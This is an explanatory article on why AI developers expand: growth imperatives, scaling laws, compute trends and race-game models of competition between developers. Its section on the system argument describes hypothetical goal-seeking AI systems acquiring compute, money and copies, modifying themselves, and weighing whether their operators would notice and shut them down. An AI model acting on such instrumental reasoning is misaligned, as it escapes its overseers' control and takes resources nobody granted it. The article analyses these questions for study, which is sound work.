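# Incentives for AI developers and AI systems to grow, scale or self-modify

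## The growth argument and its terms

The growth argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) expands under pressures that no single participant can stop. One version is that developers, the companies that build AI models, all keep growing because rivals, investors and their own organisations punish any developer that doesn't. The other is that an AI system that pursues goals would try to get more resources and more ability because these would help it achieve its goals. People who build, fund and study AI use both versions, and "growth" means something different in each.

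For a developer, growing can mean adding compute (the computing power that trains and runs models, often counted in operations), raising capital, hiring staff, winning users, or increasing capability (the range and difficulty of the tasks its models can do). These tend to move together, but a company can double its users without training anything new. It can also increase capability on the chips it already owns if its researchers find better methods, an improvement known as algorithmic progress.

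For an AI system, growing can mean acquiring compute, money or access to other computers, or running as more copies. It can also mean self-modification, which is changing its own instructions, code or weights (the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds). Or the system may help to design or train a successor, a later model. If successors go on to build still more capable successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Editing its own standing instructions, or prompt, takes little more than permission to write to a file, while changing its weights takes training hardware. A successor is a different model and may not share its predecessor's goals.

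### Making and paying for a frontier model

Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable in the world, build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards it for completing tasks, such as writing code that works. The developer pays for all of this before the first sale, then pays for more compute every time a customer uses the model. Its revenue comes from subscriptions and usage fees. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016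 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. At that rate the cost rises about eightyfold in five years, not counting salaries or the cost of serving users. Google can use money from its older businesses to pay for this. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on outside investors, and the stock market is now becoming another source of money for developers. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) notes that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, that Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, and that observers expect OpenAI to follow in 2027. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, SpaceX is competing to catch them, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind.

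### Does a firm have to grow?

Economists have argued since Marx about whether firms have to grow, and much of the disagreement is about what "have to" means. Marx held that competition forces each capitalist to keep enlarging his capital just to preserve it. The ecological economist Philip Lawn replied that the law of survival is "profit or die", not "grow or die". Richters and Siemoneit (2017), in *Fear of stagnation*, review the exchange and agree with Lawn on the narrow point. A firm that covers its costs and gives the surplus to its owners can in principle survive at the same size indefinitely. Owners who insist on higher profits can get them by improving the product or cutting costs, without selling more.

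They think the reply fails once technology changes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter pointed out that a competitor with a decisively cheaper or better product threatens established firms' existence, not just their profit margins. To keep revenue above costs, those firms must buy the new technology too, and in most industries this makes them bigger. Richters and Siemoneit (2019), in *Growth imperatives*, call this a "systematic necessity to net invest", where net investment is what a firm spends beyond replacing what has worn out. Siemoneit (2023), in *Growth imperatives as a conflict between efficiency and justice*, kept this mechanism and judged the other proposed mechanisms implausible, including the popular idea that interest on debt forces whole economies to grow.

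Their strict definition of a growth imperative requires outside conditions that force an agent to keep increasing its economic effort to avoid "existential consequences". For a firm, this means unacceptable difficulty in earning enough to cover its costs. Pressure below that threshold is only a "growth driver". Richters and Siemoneit (2019) explain in *Wachstumszwang* that the environmental economist Hans Christoph Binswanger had drawn a similar distinction in German, using *Zwang* (compulsion) where falling profits end in bankruptcy and *Drang* (urge) everywhere else.

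For AI, the weaker pressures also need to be divided into those that come from the situation and those that come from the actor, which gives four terms.

An incentive to grow is a feature of an actor's situation that makes expanding more rewarding than not expanding. The actor can still choose not to expand and accept the smaller reward. A drive is a disposition of a person, a firm or an AI system to expand whether or not it benefits from doing so. For example, a founder who keeps building data centres at a loss has a drive to expand. What economists call a "growth driver" is usually an outside pressure, so it is closer to an incentive than to a drive. A growth imperative is a situation in which an actor must keep expanding to survive.

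Selection pressure is a process in which expanding variants become more common, even if nobody wants them to. Two firms might start at the same size, with one paying out its profit and staying that size while the other reinvests and grows by half each year. After five years, the first firm would make up about 12 percent of the pair. It would still earn as much as before, but anyone surveying the industry would mostly see the second firm's habits. Richters and Siemoneit cite evidence of a similar process in ordinary markets, where output and jobs shift from firms that innovate little to firms that innovate a lot.

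Some researchers question whether survival should be the test of growth dependence. Janischewski, Bohnenberger, Kranke and colleagues (2026), in *Defining growth dependence*, add a category for systems that survive without growth but can no longer do their job adequately, such as a labour market that stops providing enough employment. Driouich and Kallis (2025), in *Sustaining power through economic growth*, object that sorting cases by how bad the outcome would be does not explain what produces the need for growth. They argue that an institution depends on growth when growth is what maintains a particular balance of power between groups. They write about national economies, but the point also applies to companies. A developer that stops growing might survive as a business while its founders lose control of it or its early investors lose their money, which can feel to them like the end of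 the company. Anyone who claims that a company "cannot survive" without growth should therefore specify whether they mean the company itself, its independence, or its present leadership.

### Two test cases

Suppose a developer sells access to one good model for $10 billion a year. Running the model costs half of that, and staff and offices cost a fixed $2 billion. If the company stops training new models, it makes $3 billion a year and can pay all of it out. It has an incentive to expand if a new model would earn back more than it costs. Its managers may have a drive to expand in any case. Whether it faces an imperative depends on how fast the old model loses customers to better ones. If revenue falls by 40 percent a year, and running costs fall with it, the company is losing money in the third year. At 10 percent a year, it stays in profit until the tenth. Whether a developer could live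 off its present model therefore depends on how fast that model's revenue falls, and people who disagree about the imperative are often disagreeing about that rate without saying so.

A bakery that buys a new oven when the old one breaks is not growing, but an AI developer may have to grow just to replace its model with a competitive one. On the trend that Schön and colleagues cite, a developer that wants its next model to match its rivals' next models must spend more than twice as much each year as the year before. Keeping its position therefore requires net investment, which is the mechanism Richters and Siemoneit describe, but with investment rising unusually fast. A developer can avoid this by accepting a lower position, since algorithmic progress keeps lowering the price of any fixed level of capability and a follower can offer last year's quality cheaply. Richters and Siemoneit allow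 that some firms survive without growing, though usually in niches.

A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, $8 billion in annual costs and $3 billion in the bank would run out of money in a year. If its investors will put in more only if its next model beats the last one, it must either deliver that model or cut the company down to a size its sales can support. Drive hardly matters here, because even a chief executive with no appetite for growth would face the same choice. Whether the company faces an imperative depends on whether it can still shrink, since the definition requires outside conditions and the company chose its own cost base. If it can shrink, it has a strong incentive to grow rather than an imperative, though the alternative is unpleasant. If leases, debts and contracts rule shrinking out, it faces an imperative, though one partly of its own making. Selection also plays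 a part, since investors who fund only companies with improving models will fill the industry with such companies, whatever their founders originally wanted.

Real companies mix the two cases. So far Anthropic is like the first developer, with years of money in hand and no immediate need to grow. Its prospectus did show a net loss of $80.7 billion on $16.3 billion of revenue, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to the accounting for notes that have in effect already turned into shares, which the company had to revalue when its share price rose. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Parekh adds that its revenue now exceeds its compute costs. However, Anthropic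 has also committed itself to roughly $800 billion of compute. Its cash would cover about a sixth of that, and the rest has to come from future sales or new capital, so these commitments may well compel it to grow, like the second developer.

### The developer argument, premise by premise

The argument about developers runs as follows.

1. Expansion buys capability.
2. Capability buys an advantage over rivals.
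3. Falling behind is ruinous.
4. So each firm expands whatever the others do.
5. So all of them expand faster than they would jointly choose.

The first premise is technical and rests mainly on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. The second premise is about markets, and it is weaker if rivals can copy an advance within months.

Premise 3 is the growth imperative, which people infer too readily from premise 2. The leader can have an advantage without the runner-up being ruined. Whether falling behind ruins a firm depends on how readily customers switch, how much cash the firm has and what it has promised its creditors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that its business will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement. This is a frontier developer asserting premise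 3 about itself in a legal document, but it is only modest evidence that the premise is true. A prospectus is written to sell shares and to protect the seller against later lawsuits by listing everything that could go wrong. Parekh counts 94 pages of risks in this one.

The conclusion in step 5 can hold without premise 3, though. If expanding is merely more profitable than holding back, and every firm chooses the more profitable option, they all still expand. The imperative changes what happens to a firm that holds back. Such a firm earns less under an incentive, which its owners can decide to accept, but under an imperative it doesn't survive to continue its restraint.

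The words "whatever the others do" in step 4 are ambiguous. On the strong reading, a firm would expand even if every rival stopped, because it could then pull ahead. On the weaker reading, it expands because its rivals do, and would gladly stop if they stopped. While everyone is expanding, firms behave the same way in both cases, but the remedies differ. An agreement that firms can trust is enough in the weaker case, but in the strong case it also needs penalties, because each signatory has a reason to cheat. The difference can be stated exactly in race games, which are mathematical models where rivals trade speed against safety to be first. Anthropic's stated position fits the weaker reading. Mowshowitz reports that the company will not undertake pacing (deliberately slowing capability growth without stopping development) on its own, and wants most of the measures to bind the whole industry.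 However, a firm that privately preferred to race could take the same position without giving anything up.

Step 5 also assumes that the firms would jointly choose a slower pace, which the first four steps do not establish. If their leaders want to go this fast anyway, competition gives them a respectable reason to do so rather than trapping them.

### The system argument

The second argument is that almost any goal is better served with more capability and more resources, so a capable goal-seeking system will seek them. A system that proves theorems would prove more of them with twice the compute. One that manages a fund would earn more with better forecasts, and one that answers letters could answer more of them as ten copies. Compute, money and skill are instrumental goals, meaning things worth seeking because they help with almost any other goal. The argument therefore applies even if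 nobody has built a system that values growth for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form in 2008.

In the terms set out above, the first half of that sentence describes an incentive and the second half predicts behaviour. The incentive leads to the behaviour only if several conditions hold. The system must have goals that extend beyond its current task, since a program that stops once it has written a letter gains nothing from a larger computer the next day. It must recognise that it can expand. It must also expect the benefits of trying to outweigh the drawbacks, which include the chance that its operators notice and shut it down. Self-modification has a further drawback, because a system that rewrites its own weights may end up with different goals and so be less likely to achieve its present ones. Those who find the argument convincing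 expect these conditions to hold more often as systems become more capable and take on longer tasks. Sceptics doubt that trained models have the required kind of goals.

Unlike a company, an AI system rarely faces a growth imperative in the plain sense of having to grow to survive, because its survival depends mostly on whether people choose to keep running it. Selection pressure therefore matters more. If developers keep, copy and build on the systems that get more done, and if systems that gather resources get more done, those systems will spread even if none of them aims to. A developer can also grow a system that has no drive to grow. If a company uses its models to work on their successors because doing so is profitable, it has started a form of recursive self-improvement that the company's incentive alone can explain.

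## How much capability more computing power buys

The first premise of the developer argument is that expansion increases capability. The evidence for it began with measurements of how well models predict text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the model's error, or loss. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one gives zero, so lower is better.

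### Two formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, another name for weights. Error fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. For compute, with the model's size chosen to suit the budget, the curve was

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where L is the error, C is the compute and C_c is a fitted constant. Under a formula like this, called a power law, multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always cuts the error by the same percentage. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. The next 11 percent costs ten times as much again, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

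Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a different formula:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that no model can remove, because language itself is unpredictable. The other two terms are the error due to finite model size and finite training data. Training compute is roughly six times N times D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more training tokens.

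The two teams disagreed about that choice. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. To test their rule, they built Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives an error of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The better training recipe improved capability without extra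 compute, which is a form of algorithmic progress.

If a developer used ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between size and data, the formula predicts that the error would fall by less than 4 percent, to 1.86. The error above the floor would shrink by almost a third, from 0.25 to 0.17. People can describe the same improvement as trivial or substantial depending on whether they count the floor, and nobody knows exactly where the floor is. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and disputed the confidence intervals on the fitted numbers.

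### A forecast of error, not of usefulness

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out. Before scaling laws, whoever approved the budget had to trust a researcher's hunch that the bigger model would be better. With a scaling law, the developer can train a series of small models for a small part of the budget, fit a curve to their errors and extend it to predict the large model's error. If the prediction is disappointing, the developer can change the plan before buying the chips. This made a big training run look less like a research gamble and more like building a factory, where the main uncertainty left for an investor was whether customers would pay for the result.

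The curve relating computing power to average error is a poor guide to a model's usefulness, because usefulness doesn't rise in proportion as error falls. Suppose a programming job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes fewer than one job in a hundred. At 99 percent it finishes 37 in a hundred, and at 99.9 percent about 90. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore leave a model useless for years and then make it valuable within one or two generations. After that, further improvement on the same job adds almost no value. Average error also doesn't show which skills improved. It can fall because a model learned to spell rare surnames or because it learned arithmetic, and customers care much more about arithmetic.

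Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of capability, even a direct one, has equal units the way a thermometer does. Claims that progress is exponential or that it has hit a wall both assume equal units. Without them, nobody can say precisely whether more computing power brings diminishing returns in capability, though it certainly does when returns are measured in error.

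### What drove the gains of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining error of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining error an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. A Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets OpenAI's errors beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

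| OpenAI model | Pretraining error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly by making it larger, predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. o1 and o3 owe their advantage to reinforcement learning, which also takes compute, but neither scaling law covers that use of compute.

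Progress in pretraining sped up again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the sudden change is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI used only a small test set. Anthropic's figures make an artefact less likely. Its error on its own test text was 0.279 for three successive models up to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

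All these curves show error against time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plotted against training compute, because without such a plot an outsider can't tell how much of the fall came from more compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is about 170 times Gopher's compute, and well below what outsiders had tended to assume the models used. In March 2025 Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model either, though later ones would be much bigger, according to Mollick's account as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Kaplan now thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without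 ever using 10^26 operations in a single training run. Anthropic has an interest in how regulators measure models, but Kaplan's account is still the best evidence available because he knows the real numbers.

Outside estimates point the same way. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a capability costing $60 million in compute one year would cost $10 million the next. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. His colleague Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents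 grew 4.6-fold. If a developer's compute grew in line with the world's total and its methods improved sixfold a year, its effective compute would double about four times a year, with roughly 2.6 of those doublings coming from methods and 1.4 from chips.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives reason to treat the sixfold figure as a rough guess. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the 10^26 line, and the study tested only public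 methods and only pretraining. Progress inside the companies may well have been faster.

### The case against size

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that adding compute has become an unreliable way to improve a model. Small models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. For example, on the public index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Llama 3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, scores 116.6 and the older Falcon-180B, with 180 billion, scores 111.3, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Hooker also points out that researchers can delete many of a large network's weights after training with little harm, which suggests that the model had more capacity than it needed.

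This evidence weakens the case for size more than the case for compute. Developers often train small models for longer, using more compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends for their size. Comparing models by parameter count can therefore understate how much compute went into training a small one.

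In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker reject the assumptions that better performance comes from greater scale and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They also argue that demand for compute grows faster than performance, which makes the pursuit of scale unsustainable, draws research away from fields such as health and education, and concentrates power in the few firms that can afford it. The scaling formulas do imply diminishing returns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the 2020 law and notes that each doubling of a model's size or data lowers its error by only a few percent.

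The obvious reply is that capability has kept rising quickly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and linked the change to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's best score rose by about eight points between February and April 2026, a gain that had previously taken around six months. By 机器之心's figures, Anthropic's best model went from 169.9 in June to 179.4 for its strongest public model and 186.3 for the unreleased one in November. Lewis's warning about scales applies to all these numbers, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stalled.

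They are much easier to reconcile with what Hooker actually argues, since better methods account for so much of the rise. The same goes for Varoquaux and colleagues' first point. Their second is probably right too, because plenty of useful work doesn't need a frontier model. But that helps a frontier developer little, because its business is selling the best model available, and its followers can also sell a cheap model that is good enough for most purposes.

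Data may be the more serious limit. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (Kebande, 2026) lists the finite supply of good human text among the obstacles to further scaling, alongside energy and cost, but offers no new measurements. Patel and Han's experiment strengthens this concern, because most of the efficiency gains they found came from better data, and companies can't keep improving their data forever by filtering the same internet. Patel and Han don't know how far text written by AI models can make up for the shortage. The fall in pretraining error during 2026 suggests that the leading companies haven't run out of good data yet, although it doesn't show how they avoided running out.

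### Larger models, better methods or more research compute

Better methods have not replaced compute. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods do little or nothing for small models and become more valuable as training compute grows. His invented example is a technique that saves 10 percent at 10^20 operations and makes a run four times as efficient at 10^25. A company with only small computers might test that technique and discard it. Patel and Han suspect that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

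It is also uncertain how much progress to credit to computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and training spreads over more of them. If they succeed, the share of each chip's power that a company uses stays the same from year to year, and an outsider records the whole gain as growth in compute, including the part that depended on the engineers' work.

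Methods also have to be discovered, and discovery uses compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out a simple model of this, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

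$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

With the same staff, ten times the research compute would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. This estimate depends on assumed exponents, so the exact figure means little. Research needs both people to come up with ideas and chips to test them, so anything that makes researchers more productive, including AI assistants, also makes extra chips more valuable to them.

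The first premise therefore holds in a changed form. Its weakest version is that a developer needs ever larger models, since o3 outperformed GPT-4.5 and Anthropic advanced the frontier with training runs under 10^26 operations. The claim that a developer needs better methods is well supported, but a company can't buy those methods directly. It can buy the means to look for them, so the strongest version of the premise is that giving good researchers more compute speeds up improvement. Even a developer that stopped increasing the size of its training runs would still have good reason to build another data centre.

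## Competition between developers as a reason to expand

A developer with good researchers would have reason to buy more compute even without rivals. The developer argument is the stronger claim that better models bring an advantage over rivals (premise 2), that each firm therefore expands whatever the others do (step 4), and that all of them go faster than they would jointly choose (step 5). Researchers usually test these claims with race games. The modeller lists what each firm can do, assigns a payoff to every combination of choices, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own. The mathematics is often simple, and most disagreement is about the payoffs.

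### One prize, three games

Suppose two firms can each race to build a powerful system or hold back. The firm that finishes first gets a prize worth 30, but only if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, each firm loses 100, whether or not it raced. A firm that races alone is sure to finish first, and if both race, each is equally likely to finish first. If neither races, both get zero.

If one firm races alone and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent, its expected payoff is 0.85 × 30 − 0.15 × 100 = 10.5, while the firm that held back expects −15. If both race and the risk rises to 25 percent, each expects 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 100 = −13.75. The table shows these payoffs and the same calculations for two other pairs of risks.

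| Risk with one racer / two racers | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 25% | 0 | 10.5 | −15 | −13.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% / 30% | 0 | 10.5 | −15 | −19.5 | Chicken |
| 25% / 30% | 0 | −2.5 | −25 | −19.5 | Stag hunt |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 10.5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −13.75 instead of −15 if the rival races. Both firms therefore race and expect to lose 13.75, although both would get zero if neither raced. This is the strong reading of step 4. A promise to hold back does little to prevent this, because a firm that believes its rival's promise gains 10.5 by breaking its own. An agreement needs a penalty larger than 10.5 and a way to detect cheating before the race ends.

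In the game of chicken, the second racer adds five more points of risk, so a firm facing a determined rival does better to stay out and lose 15 than to join and lose 19.5. Each firm still wants to be the one that races, so each has a reason to look committed, for instance by signing contracts for data centres early, in the hope that the other backs down. This is risky because both may commit at once. A pact for both to hold back needs the same penalty as before, because a lone racer still gains 10.5.

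The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who go after hares if they doubt one another. A firm that races alone loses 2.5, so neither firm wants to start. But if its rival races, a firm loses less by racing too than by staying out. This is the weaker reading of step 4, so trust is enough to sustain an agreement. With these numbers, a firm does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 69 percent likely to do the same, and inspections could give it that confidence.

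Two quantities separate the games. Racing alone pays if the risk with one racer is below 30/130, or about 23 percent. Joining a race pays if half the prize outweighs the extra danger:

$$15(1-p_2) > 100(p_2-p_1)$$

where p₁ is the risk with one racer and p₂ the risk with two. A very dangerous race can therefore still attract a second firm, provided that the second firm adds little danger of its own. At 25 and 40 percent, racing is the worse choice whatever the rival does. At 5 and 8 percent, both firms race and each expects 5.8, which is better than the zero they would get from a mutual stop, so neither would want an agreement to stop. Step 5 needs a risk high enough for the firms to regret the race and an added risk low enough for them to join it anyway.

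People who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do any cognitive task a human can, generally assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The paper argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race as well. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the same assumption and includes sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. The sliders are useful because a difference of a few percentage points can change which game the firms are playing.

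### Cutting safety to finish first

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the model of this choice that later papers keep citing.

1. Each of n teams has a capability c somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
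3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

A high μ means skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

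Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and a team prefers its own success by e. However, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

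$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Extra teams make things worse because a team pays for its carelessness only when it would have won anyway, which happens less often in a crowd. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe and brings the risk with five teams down to 60 percent.

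The model's most surprising result is that information about capabilities also raises the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety in proportion to that capability, and the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so it takes few precautions when the other team is close behind, and the chance of disaster rises to 42 percent.

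There are exceptions. When capability matters little (low μ) and enmity is low, full information can be safer than private information. When capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams can help, because weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against many others. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the formulas give a risk of 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

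The model explains why a race might be careless, but not why a developer would buy another data centre, because every team builds its AI regardless and chooses only how careful to be. It also assumes premise 2, since a single winner gets everything. If enmity (e) is zero, no team cuts corners. An enmity of 1 might describe investors who lose all their money when a rival wins, but it is an odd description of people who would also have to live through the disaster.

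### Splitting resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of existential disaster but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

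They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size, and that firms still race above that size, where achieving AGI has negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

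The first row of the table has the same feature. When both firms race, the risk is 25 percent, so even a firm that knew it would win would expect 0.75 × 30 − 25 = −2.5, compared with −15 if it stayed out. A firm racing alone would expect to profit from success, but neither firm would if both raced, so the critical size lies between one and two.

The effect of extra resources on the risk of doom depends on the same cutoff. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. With few firms they can also lower the risk, because each firm has room to spend on safety, but in a crowded market they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. In this model, policies that can help include fewer firms, binding commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public project that competes with the private ones. The model would also explain why some executives call for regulation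 while spending billions on development, since a rule that binds every firm eases the competitive pressure on each.

The advice to have fewer firms is less secure than it looks. One of the three economists had reached a different conclusion about numbers a year earlier. In the model of Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, firms choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, and only the loosest choice determines the risk of catastrophe. All firms end up equally loose, and the pressure on each to go further is

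$$\alpha\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1+\pi/N}$$

where N is the number of firms, π is the prize divided by the cost of a catastrophe, and α measures how decisively the stronger technology wins. For a prize of 30 and a catastrophe costing 100, the pressure is 0.065α with two firms, 0.045α with five and 0.026α with ten. A single firm feels none. Two is the worst number here because in a crowd a small step rarely decides who wins.

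The two results conflict because the models differ in their assumptions about danger and resources. In the earlier model, loosening restrictions takes no resources, and a tenth reckless firm adds no danger beyond that of the first nine. In the later one, firms have to take resources away from safety to go faster. Regulators would need to know which model is closer to the truth before using either to decide on a merger, and nobody has measured that.

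### When rivals can respond

Developers watch one another and can change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a game between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero, a complete pause, and one. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than one. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same speed.

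Fudenberg and Koh compare two possible equilibria, racing and pacing. In pacing, the leader stops until safety or its rival catches up. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only pacing is when the hazard is high. At levels in between, both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't remove the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

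Their condition for the two firms to prefer pacing together over racing together, starting level at the edge of safety, is

$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where λ is the hazard of the race expressed as a constant rate. If joint racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year and safety moves at half the maximum speed, the threshold is 5 percent a year. Below that, the firms earn more by racing, and step 5 is false for them. The disaster in this calculation costs firms only their future profits, though, so a pace that suits both of them could still be much too fast for everyone else.

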